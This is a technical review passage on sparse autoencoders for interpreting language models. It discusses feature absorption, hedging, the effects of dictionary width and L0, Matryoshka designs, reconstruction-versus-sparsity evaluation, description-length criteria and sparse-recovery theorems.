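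In a dictionary for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, one latent looks like a clear "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has a separate latent. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the letter direction as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the letter. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", while removing only the part outside the letter direction had no significant effect, which shows that the latent was supplying the letter.

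"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones from Gemma Scope and others trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied widely between letters. The measured rates are probably too low because they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter. The test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model moves information about the letter to the position where it will give its answer.

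Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is absent. This matters most when inactivity is supposed to be reassuring. A latent that seems to track deception might not activate on some kinds of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal those gaps.

In Chanin and colleagues' tests, latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones. The average F1 score was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Editing latents to change the letter the model names worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150. The researchers warn against inferring an optimal L0 from such averages, because rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0 and others at around 30 to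 50. No dictionary matched the linear classifier at any L0.

### Separating the effects of L0 and width

Width and L0 contribute to absorption in different ways. A "snake" latent can absorb the "starts with S" feature only if the dictionary is wide enough to have a "snake" latent, while the pressure to use few active latents rewards the absorption. If a study changes width and L0 together, its results can't be used to determine how much each matters.

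Bricken and colleagues kept the L1 coefficient fixed as they widened their dictionaries, which left L0 free to change. Their base64 example therefore doesn't isolate the effect of width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also fixed the penalty, but in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, L0 happened to stay almost constant:

| Width | L0 | Mean density | Reconstruction error |
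|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.6% | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.4% | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 1.14 |

Latents can become much more specific without any fall in L0, the average number of latents active per token. The average latent in the widest dictionary fires about a hundred times less often than the average latent in the narrowest, even though L0 is slightly higher in the widest.

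Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter in sparser (lower-L0) Gemma Scope dictionaries, and more absorption in dictionaries that were sparser or wider. Some of their comparisons change both sparsity and width. For example, they compared letter-editing results for each letter between a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 137 and one of about 65,000 latents with an L0 of 107.

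*SAEBench* is a cleaner test because Karvonen and colleagues varied width and L0 separately. Absorption fell as L0 rose but worsened as dictionaries widened from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except in Matryoshka dictionaries, where the change was minor. In Gemma Scope, absorption kept worsening up to a million latents. The main chart of the effect of width averages over L0 values from 40 to 200. Designs trained with a penalty didn't match their L0 targets exactly, so some difference in L0 remains in those averages. A second chart shows the effect of width at each L0, which avoids this problem.

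They also changed the measure so that it works at every layer and includes partial absorption. It now gives the share of the letter direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. Any active latent with even a slight positive component of that direction counts, so a higher L0 should raise the score by accident. The score fell as L0 rose, which makes the trend more convincing. However, the measure can't separate absorption from the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to a low L0, because a latent that has picked up some of "starts with S" through correlation also counts.

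Width can also vary unnoticed, because a dictionary with many dead latents is effectively narrower and has fewer specific latents to absorb anything. Karvonen and colleagues first concluded that moving from ReLU to TopK and JumpReLU made absorption significantly worse, but they later attributed the ReLU dictionaries' low absorption to dead latents. Absorption also increases with training time, which makes comparisons with the longer-trained Gemma Scope dictionaries unfair.

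These results count against very low values of L0, but they don't establish a threshold. Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the dictionary's width or sparsity isn't enough to eliminate absorption.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but sparsity can also encourage an SAE to combine independent features. Leask and colleagues use the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information, and it has no latent for "blue". With three properties of ten values each, the choice would be between 30 latents with three active and 1,000 latents with one active.

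To find out what wider dictionaries add, the researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, it is "novel". If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information the smaller dictionary already represents. The researchers called this a "reconstruction latent" and swapped it for its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by whether their decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to any direction in the smaller dictionary.

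Wider dictionaries find features that narrower ones miss. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smaller dictionary has no similar latent. Chance differences between training runs would produce far fewer novel latents, since only 6% lacked a match when the researchers compared dictionaries of the same size.

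Swapping in the reconstruction latents almost always lowered L0, as expected if they represent information the smaller dictionary already captured but with fewer active latents. Some of them resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, like a "blue square" latent that is similar to both "blue" and "square".

### Taking latents apart with a second SAE

Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, of which four were active on average. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

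The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random, though, so they were probably easy to rule out.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than accidental overlap would give. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. But the unexplained 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

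A feature's direction can also be a sum of other directions even when the feature is more than a combination of other features. Bricken and colleagues point out that related features should have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's behaviour. A model with a distinct feature for Einstein would still benefit from placing it near its features for physicists and for German names. The meta-SAE shows that the directions share parts, but not that the model lacks a separate concept of Einstein.

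Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete set of indivisible features, because narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain features that combine simpler ones. They recommend trying several widths for each task. On eight probing datasets, wider dictionaries were better for some concepts and worse for others, which supports that advice.

The sparsity penalty is the proposed reason that some latents combine several parts, but the experiments don't test this, because L0 was about 40 throughout. If the penalty is responsible, a dictionary of 49,152 latents trained at an L0 of 200 should contain fewer of these latents than one trained at an L0 of 40.

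### Hedging and nested dictionaries

Using a narrow dictionary to avoid the absorption seen in wide ones creates a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features merges parts of correlated features into the same latent. The merging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. The reconstruction error causes the merging, not the sparsity penalty, so weakening the penalty wouldn't remove it.

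A simple case shows why. Suppose that a dictionary has a latent for "animal" but no room for "pet", and that 40% of mentions of animals concern pets. If the latent fires with a value of 1 on every animal, the best direction for it is the average of what it has to rebuild, which is "animal" plus 0.4 of "pet". This lowers the average squared error per firing from 0.40 to 0.24. More generally, the bias can account for the pets that appear without the latent firing, so the amount of "pet" in the latent is

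$$P(\text{pet} \mid \text{animal}) - P(\text{pet} \mid \text{no animal})$$

This is zero if the features are independent and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Hedging and absorption damage a general latent in different ways. A hedged "animal" latent activates on the right inputs but adds some of the "pet" direction to the reconstruction each time. An "animal" latent affected by absorption has a clean direction but fails to activate on some animals. Absorption is the bigger problem when reading a list of active latents, while hedging is the bigger problem when steering a model with a latent's direction.

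Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, aim to keep general latents general. *SAEBench* used the version from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It sets a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. The first $m_j$ latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for every $j$:

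$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2$$

HierarchicalTopK varies how many latents are active, while a Matryoshka SAE varies how many are available. If the Matryoshka SAE's small dictionary includes the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent, silencing "starts with S" on the word "snake" leaves that dictionary with nothing to represent the letter. This raises its reconstruction error, so training discourages absorption. The effect applies only between levels, so if both latents are in the smallest group, the incentive for absorption remains.

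*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) likewise describes the Matryoshka design as encouraging early latents to be general and reducing absorption where features form a hierarchy. In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption at typical values of L0, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

But each inner dictionary is narrow, so the loss encourages hedging. A later "pet" latent can add what is missing when an animal is a pet, but it can't subtract the extra 0.4 when the animal is wild, because latent values are never negative. By the formula above, the amount of hedging depends on how common the specific feature is. "Snake" makes up a tiny share of words beginning with S, so keeping "starts with S" active on it causes almost no hedging. For "pet", the hedging is considerable. Giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss should reduce hedging but also weaken the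 protection against absorption. *Feature Hedging* proposes an improved Matryoshka variant based on its analysis.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. A general latent that appears at an L0 of 40 may have no counterpart at an L0 of 100.

### Real levels of detail or artefacts of sparsity

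Defenders of sparse dictionaries can argue that narrower latents are often what an interpreter wants. The base64 latents revealed a distinction that nobody had thought to look for. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since separate latents for capital and lowercase L are as easy to understand as one latent for both. The finer latents for "the" also help predict different next words, such as "dataset" and "classifier" in machine learning, and "quotient" and "subgroup" in algebra.

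However, different predictions are weak evidence that the model has a separate feature. A latent that merely combines features for "the" and "machine learning" would also promote "dataset", because its machine-learning part does. In a one-layer model, a latent's effects on the output are roughly the sum of its parts' effects, so a combined latent would almost always make different predictions, even if the model had no separate feature.

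A better test would remove the general parts from a specific latent's direction and check whether the remainder still affects the model's output. Chanin and colleagues did something similar with "short", but they removed only the letter component and measured only the effect on spelling. For the Einstein latent, one could remove the meta-latents for science, German and so on, then check whether editing the remainder changes the model's answers about Einstein specifically. If it doesn't, the latent is probably just a combination of those meta-latents.

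The boundaries between latents also help distinguish splitting from absorption. A split between capital and lowercase letters, or between digits and letters in base64, follows a rule that one can state in advance and check on new text. No such rule about first letters explains why a first-letter latent fails to fire on "short". Finding the same latents in a second training run would help less, because training on the same data favors absorption in both runs.

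The most direct evidence would come from varying L0 while holding the width, data and training method fixed. As L0 rises, latents that combine features only to reduce the number of active latents should separate into those features. For example, "blue" and "square" should fire separately, and "starts with S" should fire on "short" again. Latents for distinctions that the model itself makes should remain. *SAEBench* shows that first-letter absorption declines as expected, but neither Bricken and colleagues nor Leask and colleagues followed individual splits across values of L0.

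## Whether the sparsity–reconstruction curve can identify a good dictionary

Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually defend it by plotting reconstruction error against L0, with one point for each trained dictionary. Training one design at several levels of sparsity gives a curve that slopes downwards, because more active latents allow a better reconstruction. The design with the lower curve is considered better. For example, Gao and colleagues argued for TopK by comparing dictionaries of 32,768 latents and showing that TopK's curve ran below ReLU's and about level with that of Gated SAEs.

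A sensible argument for this rule is that if only a few latents can fire, a dictionary whose directions don't match the real features should reconstruct badly. A low error at a low L0 would then mean that the dictionary has found the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as an implicit premise of SAE evaluation.

Even if the premise holds, the rule only compares dictionaries with the same L0 or the same error. It can't identify the right L0 on the best curve unless something on the curve, such as a kink, marks it.

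### The curve for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their GPT-4 dictionaries. They divide each error by the error from always predicting the average activation, so a value of 0.30 means that 30% of the variance is unexplained. For a dictionary with $M$ latents, $k$ of them active, the formula is

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

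At a width of 131,072 latents, this simplifies to about $0.50\,k^{-0.235} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$.

| Active latents $k$ | Normalised error | Reduction per added latent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.0014 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.0003 |

Every doubling of $k$ removes about 10% of the remaining error. Each extra latent helps less than the one before, but the benefit never drops suddenly. The curve follows a power law, which has the same shape at every scale. The elbow, where the curve seems to flatten on linear axes, therefore moves to the right as the plotted range of $k$ widens.

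The formula is smooth by construction, so the evidence against a kink is that it fits the measured errors. GPT-4 could still have a typical number of active features, because the kink would be smoothed out if that number varied between tokens or if many features were only weakly active. But nobody can find the number by looking at the curve.

The formula also shows how much the comparison depends on width. A dictionary with 16.8 million latents reaches an error of 0.30 with 32 active, while one with 131,072 latents needs 256 active to reach the same error. If a plot showed both without labelling their widths, a reader would conclude that the wider dictionary came from a much better training method.

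At these values of $k$, the fit implies that even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave 17% to 20% of the variance unexplained, although such a dictionary could store every possible activation and make no error. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, which is much harder to model. The fit also fails when $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

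### A correct dictionary with a higher error

*Sparse but Wrong* challenges the sparsity–reconstruction curve most directly. In a toy model with 50 perpendicular features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the correct dictionary by hand, making each latent's encoder and decoder directions both equal to one true feature. When limited to an L0 of 5, this dictionary had a reconstruction error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary whose latents mixed features had an error of 2.73.

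The correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the eleven active features on an average input, while latents that blend features recover part of what it omits. A researcher following the usual rule of preferring lower error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained latents bore little resemblance to any feature and still gave a lower error than the correct dictionary.

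The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct dictionary because it has no bias terms, while training can fit a constant that makes up for the average contribution of the omitted features. A rough calculation suggests that adding such a constant to the correct dictionary would lower its error of 4.88 by only about 0.5, so mixing must account for most of the gap.

In this toy model, the plot favours a wrong dictionary only when L0 is below its true value of 11. Because the features are perpendicular, the correct dictionary reconstructs an input exactly once every active feature can have its own latent. No dictionary that mixes features can have an error below zero, and training at an L0 of 11 did find the correct features. Above 11, other dictionaries can also reach zero error, so the plot can't identify the correct one.

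### When the true L0 isn't enough

Dictionaries are harder to judge for language models than for this toy model, because language models' features overlap and a dictionary probably has room for only some of them. Under those conditions, reconstruction error can be a misleading measure of a dictionary's quality at any L0.

Korznikov and colleagues, for example, tested four designs on synthetic data in which some features were much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance at the true L0, so they would sit at almost the same point on the sparsity–reconstruction plot, but TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others.

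In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that reconstruction and latent quality could even rank SAEs in opposite orders. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, judged by both their directions and their firing, but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has made $k$ choices. The tests covered L0s from 15 to 45, on both sides of the true value of 34.

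A further experiment suggests that this is because Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features at 16,384 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions the features overlap more, which should make the activations harder to decompose. The other designs did explain less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, while its latents got worse. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance and making latents fire slightly less accurately.

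The Matryoshka pattern in these synthetic results also appears in real language models. In *SAEBench*, the Matryoshka design had slightly worse reconstruction but led on most of the other measures at typical values of L0, so anyone relying on the sparsity–reconstruction plot alone would have rejected it.

### Choosing an error measure

The vertical axis doesn't have to show squared error. Many papers instead report the share of prediction loss recovered when the reconstruction replaces the real activations:

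$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{SAE}}}{\ell_{\text{zero}} - \ell_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $\ell_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the activations replaced by their reconstruction, and $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activations set to zero.

Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents scores 98.2% on this measure, but almost any reconstruction looks good when compared with setting the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so much that $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ is very high. Suppose a model has a normal loss of 2, and zeroing its activations raises the loss to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18. If a less damaging baseline raised the loss only to 3, the same increase of 0.18 would give a score of 82%.

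They prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent dictionary inserted, this was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures describe the same dictionary and the same loss, but they differ so much because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a model trained with far less compute can have only slightly higher loss. The compute figure is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires a record of how loss depends on compute for similar models, which outside researchers often lack.

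Squared error and prediction loss usually agree when the dictionaries being compared are similar. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between them when L0 was fixed and only the width changed. The agreement is weaker across designs. At an L0 of 128, TopK dictionaries damaged the model's predictions less than other designs with the same squared error. This can happen because squared error weights errors equally in every direction, including directions that later layers hardly use.

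In the toy model, the correct dictionary would probably still score worse than one with blended latents if the curve plotted prediction loss instead of squared error. A blended latent carries some information about features that a clean one would leave out, and that information should improve prediction as well as reconstruction.

### Choosing the shortest description

Another idea is to replace the two axes with a single quantity, the number of bits needed to describe the activations. Fewer active latents shorten the description, but a wider dictionary lengthens it because identifying which latents fired takes more bits. The best dictionary would be the one that gives the shortest description.

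Bricken and colleagues tried an early version of this, which counted the information in both the latents and the remaining error. The total didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they instead used several signs together, including manual inspection, the density of the latents, reconstruction error and toy models.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, revived the idea with one important change. Instead of putting a price on the remaining error, they hold it constant. Their method, which they call MDL-SAE after the principle of minimal description length, works as follows:

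1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
2. Train dictionaries of different widths and L0s that meet it.
3. Round the latents' values as coarsely as possible without exceeding the limit.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits needed to send them, and add up the results.
5. Keep the dictionary with the lowest total.

They tested it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, with an error limit of 0.0150 and about 5 bits for each non-zero value. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 had latents for small fragments or indistinct patterns. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is appealing because a person might also describe a digit by its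 strokes.

#### What the bit counts reward

For language models, Ayonrinde and colleagues give only a rough calculation, based on an upper limit of

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

bits per token, where $B$ is the number of bits for each value. A published dictionary for GPT-2 small has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, which at 7 bits per value comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits, though without the dictionary's loss of 7% of the variance.

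They also consider a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate that it needs 13,993 bits. They get this figure by multiplying the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits needed to name the latent, but the formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The extreme dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary one, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

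Even this margin disappears if the dictionary stores only activations that actually occur. Naming one of 8 billion stored activations takes 33 bits, so each token would need about 40 bits. The main objection to such a dictionary is that it must be sent too, which takes 5,376 bits for every stored activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because they become negligible as the data grows, but that holds only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data.

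The two GPT-4 dictionaries on Gao and colleagues' curve with an error of 0.30 can be compared using the same formula. The one with 256 of 131,072 latents active requires 6,144 bits, and the one with 32 of 16.8 million active requires 992. The wider, sparser dictionary is therefore much better by description length, although wide, sparse dictionaries are the most prone to absorption.

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that their measure can limit unnecessary splitting. Suppose that features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0. The number of bits depends on how often the features occur together:

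| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

So the shortest description keeps independent features separate, as one would want for "blue" and "square". But it gives correlated features a combined latent even if the language model represents them separately.

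Absorption is a similar case. If 10% of tokens concern animals and 2% concern birds, encoding separate "animal" and "bird" latents takes 0.610 bits per token. If the "animal" latent doesn't fire on birds, the total falls to 0.544, so absorption shortens the description for an ordinary SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree-shaped code that encodes the "bird" latent only when the "animal" latent is active. This takes 0.541 bits and keeps the "animal" latent active on birds, but it requires a different kind of SAE.

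#### The need for equal errors

*Sparse but Wrong* objects that the method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of a given width. A fair comparison requires dictionaries with equal error, but at a fixed width, changing L0 changes the error. Keeping the error constant requires changing the width as well, so the method picks a combination of width and L0, and only for one chosen error limit. A stricter limit could give a different combination, and the method provides no way to decide which limit is right.

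Adding a penalty for the error would remove this restriction, but Bricken and colleagues had already tried something similar without success. The information measure may still help find the right width. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that in earlier synthetic experiments by Bricken and colleagues, the measure "bounced" at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features, and they see a similar bounce on MNIST. No such result exists for a large language model, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that training enough dictionaries to look for one would be expensive.

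### Uses that remain

The curve works best for a narrow question, such as whether a change to the SAE makes better use of the same latents. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed function that sets how strongly each latent fires with a trainable one. They started from existing SAEs, added 20 parameters to each, and continued training with L0 held at its original value. Reconstruction error fell for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on three language models. Width and L0 stayed the same, so neither can explain the improvement.

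The decoder directions could also change during this extra training, so a lower error might have come from more mixing. When Yin and colleagues kept the new function frozen, most of the gain over ReLU disappeared, which shows that the function was responsible for the gain. They also found no loss of accuracy in sparse probing.

Gao and colleagues similarly used reconstruction error to diagnose the problem with ReLU dictionaries. They kept the directions and the choice of active latents fixed and adjusted only the latents' values to minimise the error. The values tended to rise in ReLU dictionaries but not in TopK dictionaries, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk the ReLU values. The adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so the rest must come from the directions or from which latents fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that correcting shrunken values is a different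 problem from finding the true concepts, and recommend reporting reconstruction, sparsity, the meaning of latents and prediction loss separately.

Reconstruction error is also a good way to detect a dictionary that has learned very little. In Korznikov and colleagues' controls on Gemma-2-2B, freezing the decoder of a JumpReLU SAE at random directions cut the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 at an L0 of 160. Single-latent probing can miss such a difference. At an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder had a probing score of 0.70, the same as the fully trained one.

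There is some evidence that dictionaries with better curves have more meaningful latents, up to a point. *MedSAE* (2025) applied SAEs to MedCLIP, a model that links medical images to text. Dictionaries with better reconstruction tended to have latents more closely correlated with a single class of image. Dictionaries with better combinations of sparsity and error also tended to have more class-specific latents, but the latents became less specific again at very low L0.

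## Whether sparse-recovery mathematics supplies a threshold

The curve of error against L0 has no natural stopping point, but the mathematics of sparse codes gives sharp limits. If few enough entries are active, a vector has only one sparse description in a given dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and a dictionary of 32,768 latents, one theorem guarantees a unique description for at most 25 active entries and another for up to 1,152. The L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for this model lies between these limits.

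### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the dictionary exactly, and an activation vector is an exact sum of $k$ of its directions. If a second code with at most $k$ entries gave the same vector, subtracting one code from the other would leave at most $2k$ directions that cancel out to zero. The size of the smallest set of directions that can cancel in this way is called the dictionary's spark. As Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, the code must therefore be unique if

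$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}$$

Any 2,305 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 2,305. Directions in general position, such as random ones, reach this maximum. In that case, no two codes with up to 1,152 active entries each produce the same vector.

Calculating the spark of a particular dictionary would mean searching through an astronomical number of subsets. Mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, is much easier to compute:

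$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j}\, |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)|$$

The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, which gives the Donoho–Elad condition:

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some of them have to overlap. With $M$ directions in $n$ dimensions, the Welch bound gives the smallest possible coherence:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{M-n}{n(M-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{30{,}464}{2{,}304 \times 32{,}767}} \approx 0.020$$

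Even if the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the Donoho–Elad condition is $k < 25.4$, so it covers at most 25 active latents. Among 32,768 random directions, the closest pair would have a similarity of about 0.125, which lowers the limit to 4. In the public Gemma dictionaries with near-duplicate latents, a single pair with a similarity of 0.97 lowers it to 1.

Unlike the spark condition, the coherence condition guarantees that two fast algorithms will find the code. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one direction at a time and readjusts all the values after each step, and basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute values. Between the coherence limit and the spark limit, the code is still unique, but only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to find it.

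### What usually happens between 25 and 1,152

The coherence guarantee has to cover the worst possible combination of directions, and typical combinations are much easier to decode. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The coherence was 0.424, so the guarantee covered only one active entry, but both algorithms still recovered the correct code with up to 26. The spark condition makes codes unique up to 50 active entries, so the algorithms began to fail well below that limit.

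For random dictionaries that are much wider than the number of dimensions, the point at which basis pursuit starts to fail is approximately

$$k \approx \frac{n}{2\ln(M/n)}$$

With 2,304 dimensions and 32,768 directions, the formula gives a threshold of about 434. The change from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure becomes sharper as the problem grows. *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation* (2019) notes that the transition seems to occur at the same place for many kinds of random dictionary. A trained dictionary isn't random, though, and the formula is only approximate when there are 14 times as many directions as dimensions.

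| Condition | Limit on active entries | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, most even spread possible | 25 | Unique, and fast algorithms find it |
| Coherence, random directions | about 4 | Unique, and fast algorithms find it |
| Average case, random directions | about 434 | Basis pursuit usually finds it |
| Spark, general position | 1,152 | Unique, but possibly too hard to find |

Gemma's 200 active features would be decodable according to the average-case estimate. However, $M$ here should be the number of features in the language model, which nobody knows. The estimated limit falls to about 190 with a million features and to about 90 with a billion, so we can't determine from it whether 200 active features are decodable.

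### Assumptions that SAEs don't meet

All of these limits apply to the number of features active on a single input. A BatchTopK dictionary with an average L0 of 20 is below the coherence limit of 25 on average, but some tokens can have more than 80 active latents. Lowering L0 doesn't satisfy the limits, because it doesn't change how many features are active in the language model.

The results so far also assume that the sum is exact. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse codes is in general unstable when there is noise, and prove that it is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. If noise of length $\delta$ is added to a code $\mathbf{f}$ with $k$ entries, the sparsest code $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ that fits to within $\delta$ satisfies

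$$\|\hat{\mathbf{f}} - \mathbf{f}\|^2 \le \frac{4\delta^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)}$$

At the smallest possible coherence, the bound allows an error in the code of up to 2.5 times the length of the noise with 10 active entries, and 16 times with 25. The BatchTopK dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B left 15% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to noise about 0.39 times as long as the signal. Even with 10 active entries, the bound therefore allows an error about as large as the code itself.

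Bruckstein and colleagues give a condition under which orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right set of active entries despite noise. At a coherence of 0.020, even a code with a single active entry meets this condition only if that entry is at least about twice as large as the total noise. Weaker firings may still be correct, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

#### The one-step encoder

An SAE doesn't run either of these algorithms. It computes each latent from a single weighted sum, without subtracting the contribution of the latents already found.

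Suppose 32,768 features have random directions in Gemma's activation space, every active feature has a value of 1, and each latent fires when the activation's dot product with its feature's direction exceeds 0.5. The expected number of false firings would be almost zero with 25 active features, about 11 with 50, about 270 with 100, and about 1,460 with 200. It passes one at about 36 active features, far below the average-case limit for basis pursuit.

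A trained encoder can do better than this by using higher cut-offs for rare features and adjusting its directions to avoid interference from common ones. TopK would also remove most of the false firings by allowing only a fixed number of latents to fire, though it would keep some incorrect latents in place of correct ones.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe attempts to close the gap between a shared encoder and a separate sparse-coding calculation for each input. They add that a better approximation to the sparse code doesn't show that the code contains the intended linguistic features. The uniqueness theorems don't show this either. A dictionary of meaningless random directions passes the spark test for up to 1,152 active entries, while an interpretable dictionary with two nearly identical latents fails the coherence test at two active entries. So neither 25 nor 1,152 is a limit on interpretability.

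### Learning the dictionary as well as the code

An SAE has to learn the directions while learning to decode them, which is a harder problem, but some theorems cover it too. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that SAEs should learn the same features every time, adapts one of these theorems to TopK dictionaries. Suppose that two dictionaries of $M$ directions both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly with $k$ active entries per example, and that in each dictionary, different codes with at most $k$ active entries always give different vectors. The two dictionaries are then identical, apart from the order and scaling of their directions.

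The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

$$N = k\binom{M}{k}^2$$

examples. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with $k = 50$, this is about $10^{324}$, while researchers train SAEs on at most billions of activation vectors. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues tested a small case with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The formula gives 940,800 examples, but a TopK dictionary trained on 50,000 had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.63.

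Song and colleagues argue that TopK training directly aims for the theorem's conditions, but it does so only for the number of active latents. The reconstruction error on a language model is never zero. The remaining condition would hold if decoding any sparse code and then encoding the result always returned the original code. The training loss doesn't measure this, and it would be hard to achieve with a one-step encoder when many directions overlap.

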